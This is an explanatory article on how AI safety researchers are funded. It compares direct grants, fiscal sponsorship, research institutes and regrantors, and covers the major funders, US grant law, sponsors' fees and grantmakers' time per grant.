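# Funding AI safety researchers through intermediary institutes or directly

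## Direct grants, intermediaries and the funders behind them

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it is technical, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when no one appears to be watching, and some concerns law and policy. AI companies employ some of the researchers. Many others, in charities, in universities or working alone, depend on grants from philanthropists and sometimes governments. A funder can pay these researchers directly or go through an intermediary, an organisation between the original donor and the researcher that helps to hold the money, allocate it or oversee its use.

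### Four routes for $120,000

Suppose an independent researcher (one without an employer) wants to spend a year studying how to detect deception in language models. They estimate that $120,000 will cover living costs, tax, insurance and some computing power.

The simplest way to pay for this is a direct grant. The researcher applies to a funder, where a grantmaker, whose job is to find, assess and recommend grants, reads the proposal, perhaps calls a former supervisor, and recommends it to whoever approves the spending. The funder and the researcher sign an agreement, and the funder transfers the $120,000. The funder both chooses the researcher and pays them. The researcher then has to do what an employer would normally do, such as setting money aside for tax, buying insurance and filing reports. If the year produces nothing, the researcher alone has to explain that to the funder. Honest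 research often fails, so the usual penalty is that nobody funds a second year.

Even a direct grant can have an organisation behind it. For years the best-known source of small grants to individuals in AI safety was the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled money from many donors. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes one round. The fund's managers chose $923,150 of grants through independent voting and discussion, then recommended them to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that made the grants. The charity's staff checked that each grant was feasible and fitted its purposes. Donors to the fund were using an intermediary, but the individuals it funded still received direct grants, because the money went to a named person who was then responsible for tax, insurance and reporting.

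The size of the request can be an obstacle on this route. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, accepted applications from individuals in its call for AI governance proposals, due in January 2026. But *Request for Proposals*, a notice of that call, gave the typical grant as $200,000 to $2 million a year, so a request for $120,000 would have been unusually small. Coefficient later paused the call.

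A funder may like the proposal but be able to give only to charitable work, or may not want to handle an individual's paperwork. In either case it can use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own, and takes a fee. The funder signs with the sponsor, the sponsor signs with the researcher, and the $120,000, less the fee, passes through the sponsor's accounts. The sponsor is responsible for making sure that the money goes to a charitable purpose and that the records are in order. It is not responsible for the research or for choosing the researcher, whom the funder has already picked. Some grant platforms now offer fiscal sponsorship themselves. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, the platform's staff will decide whether an individual's work qualifies as charitable and provide fiscal sponsorship if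 it does. Work can meet this legal test whatever its quality.

A research institute changes much more. It employs or hosts researchers and also offers colleagues, supervision, an office or computing power. The funder signs with the institute, commonly for a large part of its budget over several years, and may never learn who the individual researchers are. The institute's managers advertise the post, interview candidates and hire the researcher, who signs an employment contract and receives a salary. If the project goes badly, the researcher answers to a manager, who can change its direction without waiting for a year-end report. The institute answers to the funder for the whole programme, in which one failed project may hardly be noticeable. FAR.AI, a research institute of this kind, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it would also support more than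 20 fellows a year, with mentorship, which offers newcomers to the field more than money.

The last route runs through a regrantor, a person whom a donor or platform has given a budget and the freedom to choose grants. For example, a regrantor who met the researcher at a workshop and has read two of their papers might decide within a week. The regrantor chooses the researcher, but the donor or a platform usually signs and pays for the grant. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) describes a version in which donors can review each grant, leave a simple checklist to the platform's staff, or let the money go out with no review. This version can also refill the regrantor's budget. If the regrantor gives a project $10,000 and a later funding round awards money to the same project, the first $10,000 of the award goes back to the regrantor to spend again. If the year goes badly, the researcher answers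 to the regrantor, and the donor may not renew the regrantor's budget.

These routes combine easily, so it matters which jobs an intermediary takes on. A regrantor can pick the researcher and a fiscal sponsor can then receive the money. In *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, invites applicants to request a grant, office space, computing power or any combination of these, so it can act as a funder, something close to an institute, or both.

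| Route | Handles contracts and payments | Judges the researcher | Follows the work week by week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | Funder and researcher | Funder's grantmaker | Researcher only |
| Fiscal sponsor | Sponsor | Funder's grantmaker | Researcher only |
| Research institute | Institute | Institute's managers | Supervisor and colleagues |
| Regrantor | Donor or platform | Regrantor | Usually researcher only |

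People who disagree about whether funders should "go through an organisation" often have different rows of this table in mind. If researchers do better with colleagues and a supervisor, that is a reason to fund institutes but not to use a regrantor, whose grantees work just as much alone as before. If donors are too busy to assess applicants, a regrantor or an institute can help them, but a fiscal sponsor cannot, because its staff do not assess research. Objections also apply only to some intermediaries. The risk that a regrantor will favour friends, for example, is not a reason to avoid a sponsor that only processes payments. Critics who say an institute's administration takes too much of a grant still have to explain who will do the researcher's payroll.

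### Who has the money

This matters more than it did a few years ago because funding has grown so much. Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The charity's best guess is that total philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion.

The largest share of the funding comes from Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011 and have supplied most of the money it has given away. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*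 (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million, perhaps because it counts more kinds of work. Some of these commitments run for two or three years, so researchers will probably receive well under $1 billion in 2026.

Most of the grants that Coefficient Giving highlights went to institutes. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which is its largest AI safety grant so far. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. The Resolution grant would cover the researcher's $120,000 year more than 1,300 times. Coefficient is also looking for people to start new organisations through Project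 Tailwind, which is not aimed at people who only want to do a year of research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, from September 2026, the project offers up to $2 million to founders who are still developing an idea and up to $20 million for building an organisation at scale.

Coefficient Giving is also an intermediary. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) explains that the new name reflects its work for a growing number of donors. When a donor's money reaches a researcher through Coefficient and an institute, Coefficient's staff have chosen the institute and the institute's managers have chosen the researcher.

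The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller and works differently. Its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, put the 2026 round at $20 million to $40 million. Outside recommenders, most of whom have other jobs, advise on where the money goes. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's recommenders and notes that three more chose to stay anonymous. Mowshowitz (2026), a recommender in four rounds, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after a first filter removed those without an initial endorsement.

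Governments also fund this work, though with less money. The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from public bodies, companies and philanthropies. In the first round, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grantees. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers that grant while the institute selects the projects, and OpenAI stated that its money would not influence the selection, as Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million. The researcher's budget of roughly £95,000 would fit that range, but the number of institutions among the applicants suggests that universities and laboratories use the programme more than people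 working alone do.

Companies have also paid into the AI Safety Fund, which leading AI developers and philanthropic partners set up in late 2023. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives its size as over $10 million. Larger sums could come from the personal wealth of people who work at these companies and from the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public and donors then spent 10% of the new philanthropic assets each year, giving would come to around $40 billion a year. That estimate covers all causes, not only AI safety, and depends on an assumption about how quickly rich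 people give money away. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how much of it might pass through Coefficient.

Anthropic has since gone public, as Chen (2026) noted in late November in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*. Chen's list of questions, first written for a strategy summit in October, opens by asking how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI. If so, a charity funded by Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Anthropic employees could lose all three sources of funding in the same month.

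Very few people decide where this money goes. In March 2026 a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient estimated that between 30 and 60 full-time equivalents worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in adjacent jobs raised it to between 70 and 90. Still, nothing else on record suggests a much bigger group. Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and made more than $140 million of grants that year. If 30 to 60 people distributed only Coefficient's expected $1 billion, each would have to place between $17 million and $33 million a year.

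Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main thing that keeps it from doing more. This claim calls for some caution, because it appears in a post that also advertises jobs at Coefficient, and 80,000 Hours, which repeats it, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder. Mowshowitz, who is not hiring, describes the same strain from inside a different fund, with a process "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. The shortage seems real, though its exact size is uncertain.

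### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

For the researcher with the $120,000 budget, the most important change of 2026 was probably the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund began in 2017, when few others were making grants in AI safety. Over nine years it made more than 820 grants, averaging about $42,000 each. They totalled just under $35 million, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant. Anyone could apply at any time without an introduction, and several organisations that later grew large got their first money from the fund.

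In 2026 the fund's managers decided to step back and close it instead of handing the name to a new team. They cited the legal burden of unusual grants, other work they thought more valuable, and a track record they regarded as personal to them. They planned to oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of the remaining balance themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest went to a successor at EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that had run the old fund.

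That successor is the Transformative AI Fund. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, whereas the old fund relied largely on people who made grants alongside other jobs. It started with a seed grant of about $1 million and is trying to raise much more. Individuals can apply on a rolling basis, and grants will typically be under $150,000. The researcher's request is therefore the right size, but the seed money would cover only eight such requests. The managers' case for small grants is also largely a case for funding organisations. They expect a great deal of philanthropic money soon and think the field lacks "absorptive capacity", meaning enough people and organisations to spend it well. They also think a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a new organisation's pilot happens. An independent researcher who doesn't intend to found an organisation is eligible, but this argument applies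 less directly to them.

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion forum LessWrong, opened Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026 as a platform where several donors consider one pool of applications. Evaluators rank the projects, and each donor decides whose ranking to follow. Habryka, who launched it, expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and a similar sum from the ARM Fund, which also concentrates on AI risk. Other participants included Moskovitz and Tallinn. Applications closed on August 22, and by mid-November the Lightcone Commons website announced that the grants had been decided. Further rounds are due about every three months.

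The platform accepts individuals, and it imported almost all the applications still open at the Long-Term Future Fund where the applicants had agreed to share them. Independent researchers have therefore lost one well-known place to apply and gained two. At the one with most of the money, though, their applications compete with those from companies and established charities, and several donors will assess them using rankings by people they trust. Even for a researcher who wants only a year's living costs, an intermediary is now likely to be involved. Which jobs does it need to do, and how much of the $120,000 is each worth?

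## Payroll, tax, visas and legal responsibility

Administration is the easiest of these jobs to price because several organisations that sell it publish their fees. It is also easy to underestimate because an employer normally does most of it without employees seeing it.

### What a direct grantee arranges alone

The $120,000 arrives in the researcher's bank account with no tax withheld. They have to find out how much of it counts as income where they live, set aside the tax and pay it on time. If $15,000 of the budget is for computing, an employer would pay the cloud provider directly, and the money would not appear on the researcher's tax return. A self-employed researcher has to keep the invoices and claim the cost as an expense, or risk paying income tax on that $15,000.

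A directly funded researcher pays for health insurance, disability cover and a pension out of the grant. One person weighing a $50,000 grant against a $50,000 job asked on an online forum which would leave them better off, and how grant holders with families manage. A UK grantee who ran a self-help project on three successive grants replied that the agreements listed them as an independent contractor and made them fully responsible for tax. They had found the pay generous, and guessed that the fund would add another 10 to 20% if that made a grantee more productive. A researcher's budget should therefore start from what an employer would spend on them, which is a good deal more than the salary.

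The experience can be harder when the grant is small. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) described four years of trying to become an alignment researcher from southern Japan. A private backer paid for nine months of that time, and rmoehn budgeted $5,000 a month to cover living costs, social insurance, time off for accounting and tax, and savings for the months between grants. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a more contented researcher also described the life as self-employment "and everything that goes with it", but expected to make about $90,000 that year, spent roughly a day on each grant application and usually had a decision within a month. Both accounts are several years old, and the second researcher depended on the Long-Term Future Fund, which has closed. Paperwork doesn't seem to have determined whether either researcher stayed in the field.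 rmoehn left after the money ran out and two funds turned down applications for more.

A directly funded researcher signs every contract personally. If an experiment runs all weekend and triples the cloud bill, the researcher owes the difference. If the researcher pays a regular helper as a contractor but that person is legally an employee, the researcher may owe back pay and a fine.

Money alone often can't solve the visa problem. A Canadian alignment researcher with independent funding wanted to move to the US or the UK for several years. Both countries had special visas for Canadians, but these required a "job". The researcher could live in London for two years without one but would then need an employer, and thought moving on those terms was a gamble. Someone suggested asking a university, but the researcher wasn't sure that one would sign off on a visa for a person living on outside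 grants.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

A fiscal sponsor can be that employer, but only under one of the two common kinds of sponsorship. Under what American lawyers call Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor, and its workers become the sponsor's employees. Under Model C, a "pre-approved grant relationship", the sponsor accepts the donation and then makes its own grant to the project, which stays separate and runs its own affairs.

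Under Model A, the researcher first applies to the sponsor, much as they would to a funder. Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety research and hosts a handful of outside teams, starts with a call about the work, the funding and the start date. Its staff then check whether the purpose is charitable, where the money is coming from and whether they have room for the project. Its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* promises a yes or no within two weeks of the call. It also asks for strong funding prospects, so the researcher needs an interested funder first.

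*Fiscal Sponsorships*, a 2025 guide from a Northeastern University School of Law clinic that advises small organisations, recommends a written agreement covering each side's responsibilities, the fee, the financial reports and the terms for leaving. The researcher should also ask how the sponsor approves spending, because waiting for approval can slow the work. The sponsor legally owns the money and has the final say on every purchase.

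The funder then pays the grant to the sponsor, which takes its fee. Ashgro, a charity that specialises in sponsoring AI safety projects, charges a percentage of the money a project receives, while Convergence charges a percentage of what the project spends. When a project spends its whole grant, the two methods cost about the same. If the researcher leaves after six months with half the money unspent, a fee on spending would be cheaper.

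Model A differs most from a direct grant in how it handles payroll. Ashgro hires the project lead, pays a salary and handles the accounting and tax compliance. The salary is still taxable, according to Ashgro's *FAQs*, because the charity's tax exemption doesn't extend to its staff. The grant normally also has to cover the employer's share of payroll tax and insurance. If the researcher's $120,000 has to cover a 7% fee and $15,000 of computing, $96,600 remains for salary, the employer's taxes and benefits combined.

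The sponsor keeps the books and files the returns. Convergence sends regular statements of the cash balance and spending, and Ashgro's online portal shows project leads how much money they have left. The researcher still has to report the research findings to the funder.

When the sponsorship ends, the project either closes or moves. The sponsor owns the project's assets, so it must transfer any unspent money or equipment the project takes with it. The Northeastern guide advises agreeing a timetable for this at the start. A sponsor in financial difficulty can also put the project's money at risk. Epoch AI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, both successfully became independent after being projects of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with a sponsorship programme.

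Model C involves much less. The researcher receives a grant from the sponsor instead of the original funder, and remains responsible for their own tax, insurance and legal affairs. To check how the money is spent, the sponsor may reimburse expenses only after the researcher has paid them, which is awkward for someone whose main expenses are rent and food. Model C can give researchers access to funders that give only to charities, but it doesn't provide a job, so it would not have helped the Canadian researcher get a visa.

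Only a Model A sponsor takes on full legal and financial liability for what the project does. Under either model, a sponsor can lose its own tax exemption if it supervises a project badly and lets it spend money on something that isn't charitable. Ashgro cannot back election candidates and can put only limited effort into influencing legislation, which includes publishing a paper in support of a proposed AI safety law. The limit on influencing legislation hardly affects someone studying deception in language models, but a researcher working on AI policy should ask about it before signing.

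### What the law asks of the funder

Funders also have reasons to prefer making a grant to a charity rather than to an individual. In the United States, the strictest rules apply to private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one family or company. A private foundation that gives a person money for "travel, study, or other similar purposes" owes a tax on the payment unless the grant meets certain conditions.

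*IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, from the US tax authority (the IRS), sets out the conditions for a foundation's grants to individuals. The foundation must choose people objectively and without discrimination, under a procedure that the IRS has approved in advance. The grant must also be a scholarship or fellowship, a prize, or money to achieve a specific objective, produce a report or similar product, or improve a skill. A year's research on detecting deception should count as a specific objective.

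The procedure is a bigger obstacle for a small donor. The foundation has to draw its grantees from a broad enough group, using criteria related to the grant's purpose, and the people choosing must not stand to gain from the choice. It also has to collect reports showing whether grantees did the work. A family foundation that wants to pay one promising researcher it met at a conference has no such procedure.

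Still, the rules allow direct grants. The IRS approves a foundation's whole system of standards and follow-up, and the approval also covers later programmes that work in much the same way. A foundation that expects to fund individuals for years can therefore go through the process once for hundreds of grants, while a foundation with one researcher in mind would go through it for a single grant.

The researcher can also suffer if the foundation gets this wrong. In a case the IRS ruled on in 1981, a foundation asked for approval, heard nothing for 45 days and treated its procedure as approved, as the regulations allowed. The IRS later rejected the procedure. The remaining instalments of grants already awarded were exempt from the tax, but any renewals were not. A researcher hoping for a second year would do well to ask whether the foundation has an approval letter.

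A private foundation can avoid the need for approval by giving to a public charity that then pays the researcher. The IRS does not treat this as a grant to the individual as long as the charity undertakes and controls the project and controls the selection of the person. The selection need not be completely independent of the foundation, so the foundation can suggest a researcher, but the charity must be free to refuse. If the charity merely forwards the money, the foundation may face the tax it hoped to avoid. Model A sponsorship seems safer here because the project belongs to the sponsoring charity.

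The rules for donor-advised funds are stricter still. A donor pays money into an account at a charity, usually takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants from the account. Under the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), a charity that makes any payment from such a fund to a "natural person" owes a tax of 20% of the payment, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5%, up to $10,000. If the $120,000 went directly to the researcher, the charity would owe $24,000 and such a manager $6,000. A payment to an ordinary public charity incurs neither tax.

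The law makes an exception for accounts that fund individuals through a committee, provided that the organisation holding the account appoints the committee's members and the donor does not control it. The exception is of little use to a donor who has a particular researcher in mind. If employees of AI companies put much of their new wealth into donor-advised funds, the practical way for that money to reach independent researchers will be through sponsors and other charities.

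Legal difficulties with individual grants also contributed to the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund. Explaining the decision, the fund's outgoing lead said that several kinds of unusual grant had been legally complex for the Centre for Effective Altruism, including grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy and advocacy. Many of these grants took "disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk", although they were often the ones the lead was most excited about. Over time, the lead had begun to consider only grants that the charity could comfortably handle.

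This is one manager's account, and it doesn't separate the trouble caused by individuals from that caused by companies and advocacy. The lead also said that most of the fund's grants were well within the charity's limits and the charity's caution was reasonable. Still, the account shows that a fund set up partly to back individuals found them awkward to support even after nine years.

Applicants could see the effects before the closure. In 2025, after a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* said the fund was prioritizing requests from registered charities "for operational reasons". Individuals could still apply but were advised to allow extra time. A researcher with a fiscal sponsor could presumably have applied through the sponsor and received priority.

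The successor fund, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, still offers grants to individuals, and its staff are working on ways to make the unusual ones easier. EA Funds also argues that once a fund has a system for background checks, payments and reports, each further grant costs relatively little to administer, while a donor acting alone pays nearly the full overhead every time. EA Funds makes this argument while asking for donations, but the arithmetic is sound. The savings come from scale, though, so a large foundation with an approved procedure could make direct grants just as cheaply.

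### Programmes that require an employer

Some public programmes require applicants to belong to an institution. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Challenge Fund in March 2025 for researchers at universities and nonprofits, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The researcher's budget would fit, but a person working alone was not eligible. According to the institute's *AISI Challenge Fund*, it normally pays at the end of a project, after approving a final report. A university can cover a year of salary and computing costs until then, but few individuals could, even if they were eligible.

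The institute's larger Alignment Project looked more open, as the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* listed independent teams as eligible, alongside universities, start-ups and nonprofits. But the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) defined an affiliated person as someone with an employment contract at the host organisation for the whole funding period. A PhD student whose university did not employ them could take part but could not lead a project. Independent researchers were welcome to apply, and the organisers would usually pair them with a sponsoring organisation to receive and manage the grant.

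Under this arrangement, researchers need a host to sponsor them to get the money. The funders sign an agreement with the host and pay only the host, usually monthly in arrears. The host then pays any outside collaborators and bears the risk if one of them fails to deliver. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. The programme covers eligible overheads, including a share of the host's finance, legal and personnel costs, so the host need not take administrative costs out of the research money.

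A government has understandable reasons to fund research through host organisations. Its staff check an applicant's legal registration and finances and look for signs of fraud, and an organisation has a registration number and accounts they can examine. These checks show very little about the quality of the research. A capable independent researcher therefore still has to find a host or have the organisers find one.

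The first round of the Alignment Project has closed. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run more academic grant programmes. Researchers without a university affiliation probably can't count on those grants.

Coefficient Giving also funds people at any career stage who want to work on reducing global catastrophic risks, mainly to help them build careers. Meridian, in Cambridge, England, ran a week-long accelerator in 2026 for technical researchers starting independent projects. According to *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, Meridian would act as fiscal sponsor, so participants would not need a university or nonprofit to sponsor them.

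### When the fee pays for itself

Sponsors' fees vary more than their services do. According to the Northeastern guide, sponsors usually charge 10 to 15% for Model A and 4 to 9% for Model C. The two specialist AI safety sponsors charge less than the usual rate for Model A. Rethink Priorities' fees start at about 14% for a service that can include recruitment and event planning. Educopia, a sponsor outside AI safety, charges new projects 15% for Model A and 10% for Model C, according to its *Fiscal Sponsorship*.

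The simplest way to judge a sponsor's fee is to compare it with the value of the time the sponsor saves the researcher. Convergence charges 7%, which is $8,400 on $120,000. If the researcher's time is worth $60 an hour, Convergence covers its fee by saving them 140 hours. The table shows the same calculation for the other sponsors.

| Sponsor | Fee | Cost on $120,000 | Hours it must save | Who can use it |
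|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5–10% | $6,000–12,000 | 100–200 | Lone researchers and small teams |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% | $8,400 | 140 | Projects spending at least $100,000 a year |
| Rethink Priorities | From about 14% | From $16,800 | From 280 | Mostly teams so far |
| Educopia (Model A) | 15% | $18,000 | 300 | Projects with at least $150,000 a year |

At $60 an hour, a $120,000 grant pays for 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year, so each percentage point of the fee has to save 20 hours to be worthwhile. The same is true of a full-year grant of any size, if the researcher values an hour at what the grant pays for it.

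For a lone researcher, 140 hours a year is a lot, at nearly three hours of paperwork a week. Someone with one funder and one cloud account, living in their home country, probably spends less, though the researchers who have written about administration complain about it but don't give hours. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, credited Rethink Priorities with freeing "hundreds of hours of work", but Epoch was hiring staff at the time, and the quotation comes from Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, which advertises the service.

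The researcher could also buy the help separately. Suppose an accountant and bookkeeping software cost $3,000 a year. Convergence's service then costs $5,400 more, and has to save 90 more hours than the accountant does to justify the difference. AI tools further weaken the case for a sponsor, because they can sort receipts, draft a contractor agreement and prepare much of a tax return, and someone who studies language models for a living will probably know how to check the results. On time saved alone, this researcher probably doesn't need a sponsor.

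Accountants and software can't give a researcher charitable status, though. If a donor can give only to charities, a sponsor's fee buys access to money the researcher couldn't otherwise get. Even a small increase in the chance of funding can justify the fee. Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of raising $120,000 alone, and would keep $111,600 after the fee with a sponsor. On average, they come out ahead if the sponsor raises their chance above 21.5%. Ashgro advertises that its charity can take grants from "pretty much any source", which should raise many applicants' chances by more than 1.5 percentage points. This access doesn't help a researcher whose only likely funder is willing to pay individuals.

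The researcher could instead set up a charity. In the US, a small organisation that expects to receive no more than $50,000 a year can apply for tax exemption on a short form, and people who have done this describe it as fairly simple. A $120,000 project would need the full application. Ashgro calls the process complex, expensive and slow. It has an interest in thinking so, but it is probably right for a one-year project. The new charity would also need a board, accounts and a payroll, so the researcher would have more administration than before.

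Employment services are easier to buy separately than charitable status. Companies known as employers of record hire people on behalf of organisations that have no legal presence in a country, and Rethink Priorities uses one for staff outside the US and the UK. Visas are harder to arrange this way, since the employer usually has to satisfy the immigration authorities as well. By the end of 2025 Rethink Priorities had helped with 32 successful visa applications in the US and the UK. Even a 14% fee could be worth paying for someone in the Canadian researcher's position, who might otherwise have to stay in their home country.

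Sponsors can be hard to secure. Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest by the end of 2025 and supported 15 projects, though some of the other 180 may have withdrawn or found help elsewhere. The 15 projects spent $19.7 million in total, an average of about $1.3 million each, and took on 114 staff, so the typical client was clearly an organisation rather than an individual.

Sponsors' minimum sizes exclude many of the rest. The researcher's $120,000 is enough for Convergence but not for Educopia, and the average Long-Term Future Fund grant, about $42,000, would have been too small for either. Sponsors have reason to set minimums, since a 7% fee on $42,000 is $2,940, which has to pay for drawing up an employment contract, running payroll and filing returns, and much of that work is the same whatever the size of the project. Ashgro is an exception, and names an independent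 technical researcher with a grant as a strong candidate. Otherwise, people with small grants will mostly have to do the paperwork themselves or find an institute that will employ them.

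## The cost of judging each grant

A sponsor can run the researcher's payroll, but a grantmaker still has to decide whether the research is worth funding. Judging a small grant can take nearly as much time as judging a large one.

### Hours per grant

To assess the $120,000 request for a year of work on deception, a grantmaker has to understand the idea, find out whether other people have tried it, and judge whether this researcher can carry it out. Applicants have a reason to describe themselves favorably, so grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and neutral experts, as 80,000 Hours explains. They then decide whether to attach conditions, and they write up their recommendation. Almost all of this would take just as long if the researcher had asked for $12,000.

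Grantmakers have more to examine in a $12 million request from an institute, including its management, hiring and other funders. But they can also look at the institute's accounts, publications and often its earlier grants, and they can renew some grants very quickly. An individual applying for the first time may have only a proposal and two referees. Costs continue after the decision. Jay K, commenting on the 2026 forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, pointed out that legal risk and operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of grants, whatever their size. Grants to individuals and grants abroad often cost extra.

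A simple formula connects these hours to the amount a funder can give away:

money moved = (grantmaker hours ÷ hours per grant) × average grant size

A funder's evaluation capacity is the number of grants its staff can assess properly in a given time. Suppose a funder wants to support 100 researchers at $100,000 each. If its staff spend 20 hours evaluating each researcher, they need 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. If the funder instead gives $2 million to each of five institutes and its staff spend 60 hours evaluating each one, they need 300 hours.

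The institutes still have to find 100 researchers, though. If they also spend 20 hours on each, the total rises to 2,300 hours.

| Route for $10 million | Funder's hours | Institutes' hours | Total hours | Money moved per funder hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct grants | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| Five grants to institutes | 300 | 2,000 | 2,300 | About $33,000 |

The institutes now do most of the work, and the funder has added 300 hours. The total would fall below 2,000 hours only if the institutes could choose each researcher in under 17 hours. They might, since laboratory heads already know the subject and would interview new staff anyway. But their time is also scarce, and interviews take them away from research.

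The 20-hour figure is a guess, and it should also include the time a funder spends on people it turns down. If a funder rejects four applicants for each one it accepts, and spends three hours on each rejection, each grant takes 32 hours of the funder's time instead of 20.

The Long-Term Future Fund probably spent far less than 20 hours on each grant. It went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year from March 2022, according to a former manager's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). The fund asked its part-time managers for at least five hours a week, and in practice they worked less. Five hours a week is about 250 hours a year, enough for a dozen grants at 20 hours each. At that pace, the fund would have needed 21 managers to make 263 grants, not counting time spent on rejected applications.

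This growth made the fund slower to reply. The median reply took 29 days, a few took a very long time, and the former manager admitted that the fund could no longer reliably answer urgent applications in time. Delay can also lose a grantee. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who left a major AI company and started an organisation with Coefficient's seed money. Both had other offers and would probably have taken them if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

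Some funders deliberately check less. Manifund, a platform where regrantors decide on their own, can make a grant within days, and the training organisation BlueDot Impact gives fast grants to individuals and new projects, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Checking less makes sense for small grants. If a grantmaker's hour costs $100, 20 hours of checking costs $2,000, which is 2% of a $100,000 grant but 40% of a $5,000 one.

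AI tools can also shorten the checks. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes Coefficient's Grant Copilot, which uses Claude to gather information about an applicant and draft parts of the write-up. The research it does would normally take hours. If the tool saved eight of the 20 hours, the same staff could assess two-thirds more grants. The remaining work is harder to hand over to AI because it involves judging people and deciding which expert to believe. Applicants also have AI tools, and Coefficient now automatically rejects submissions to one of its programmes if its systems flag them as written by AI (Coefficient Giving, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

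### Checking on behalf of many donors

Banks face a similar problem with borrowers. The economist Douglas Diamond explained them in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring* (1984) as a way to save on checking: many lenders use one agent to check borrowers, so that each lender doesn't have to. His later article, *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996), gives a simpler version of the model. Let K be the cost of checking one borrower, m the number of lenders to that borrower, and S the amount that checking saves compared with lending blind. D is the cost of delegation, meaning whatever it takes to give the agent a reason to do the job properly. Delegation pays when

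K + D ≤ min[S, m × K]

In words, paying an agent must cost no more than going without checks, and no more than having every lender check separately.

Diamond's example is a business that needs $1 million from 10,000 savers with $100 each. Checking the business costs each saver $200, so together they would spend $2 million, twice the loan. Without checks, savers can't tell a borrower who has no money from one who is hiding it, and the only way to make the borrower pay is to threaten to close the business. One time in five the business does badly and the savers have to close it, which destroys $1 million, an average loss of $200,000. A banker who checks the books can avoid this loss, and Diamond puts the cost of using one at about $141,000, so delegating is cheaper.

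The savers don't need to watch the banker. The bank promises them a fixed payment, and they shut it down if it pays less. A bank with a single loan would fail as often as its borrower, and the savers would gain nothing. A bank with two unrelated loans can use the profit on one to cover a loss on the other, so it fails only when both go wrong, which happens 4% of the time. With more unrelated loans, the risk of failure approaches zero. The banker keeps whatever is left after paying the savers, and so has a reason to check the loans carefully.

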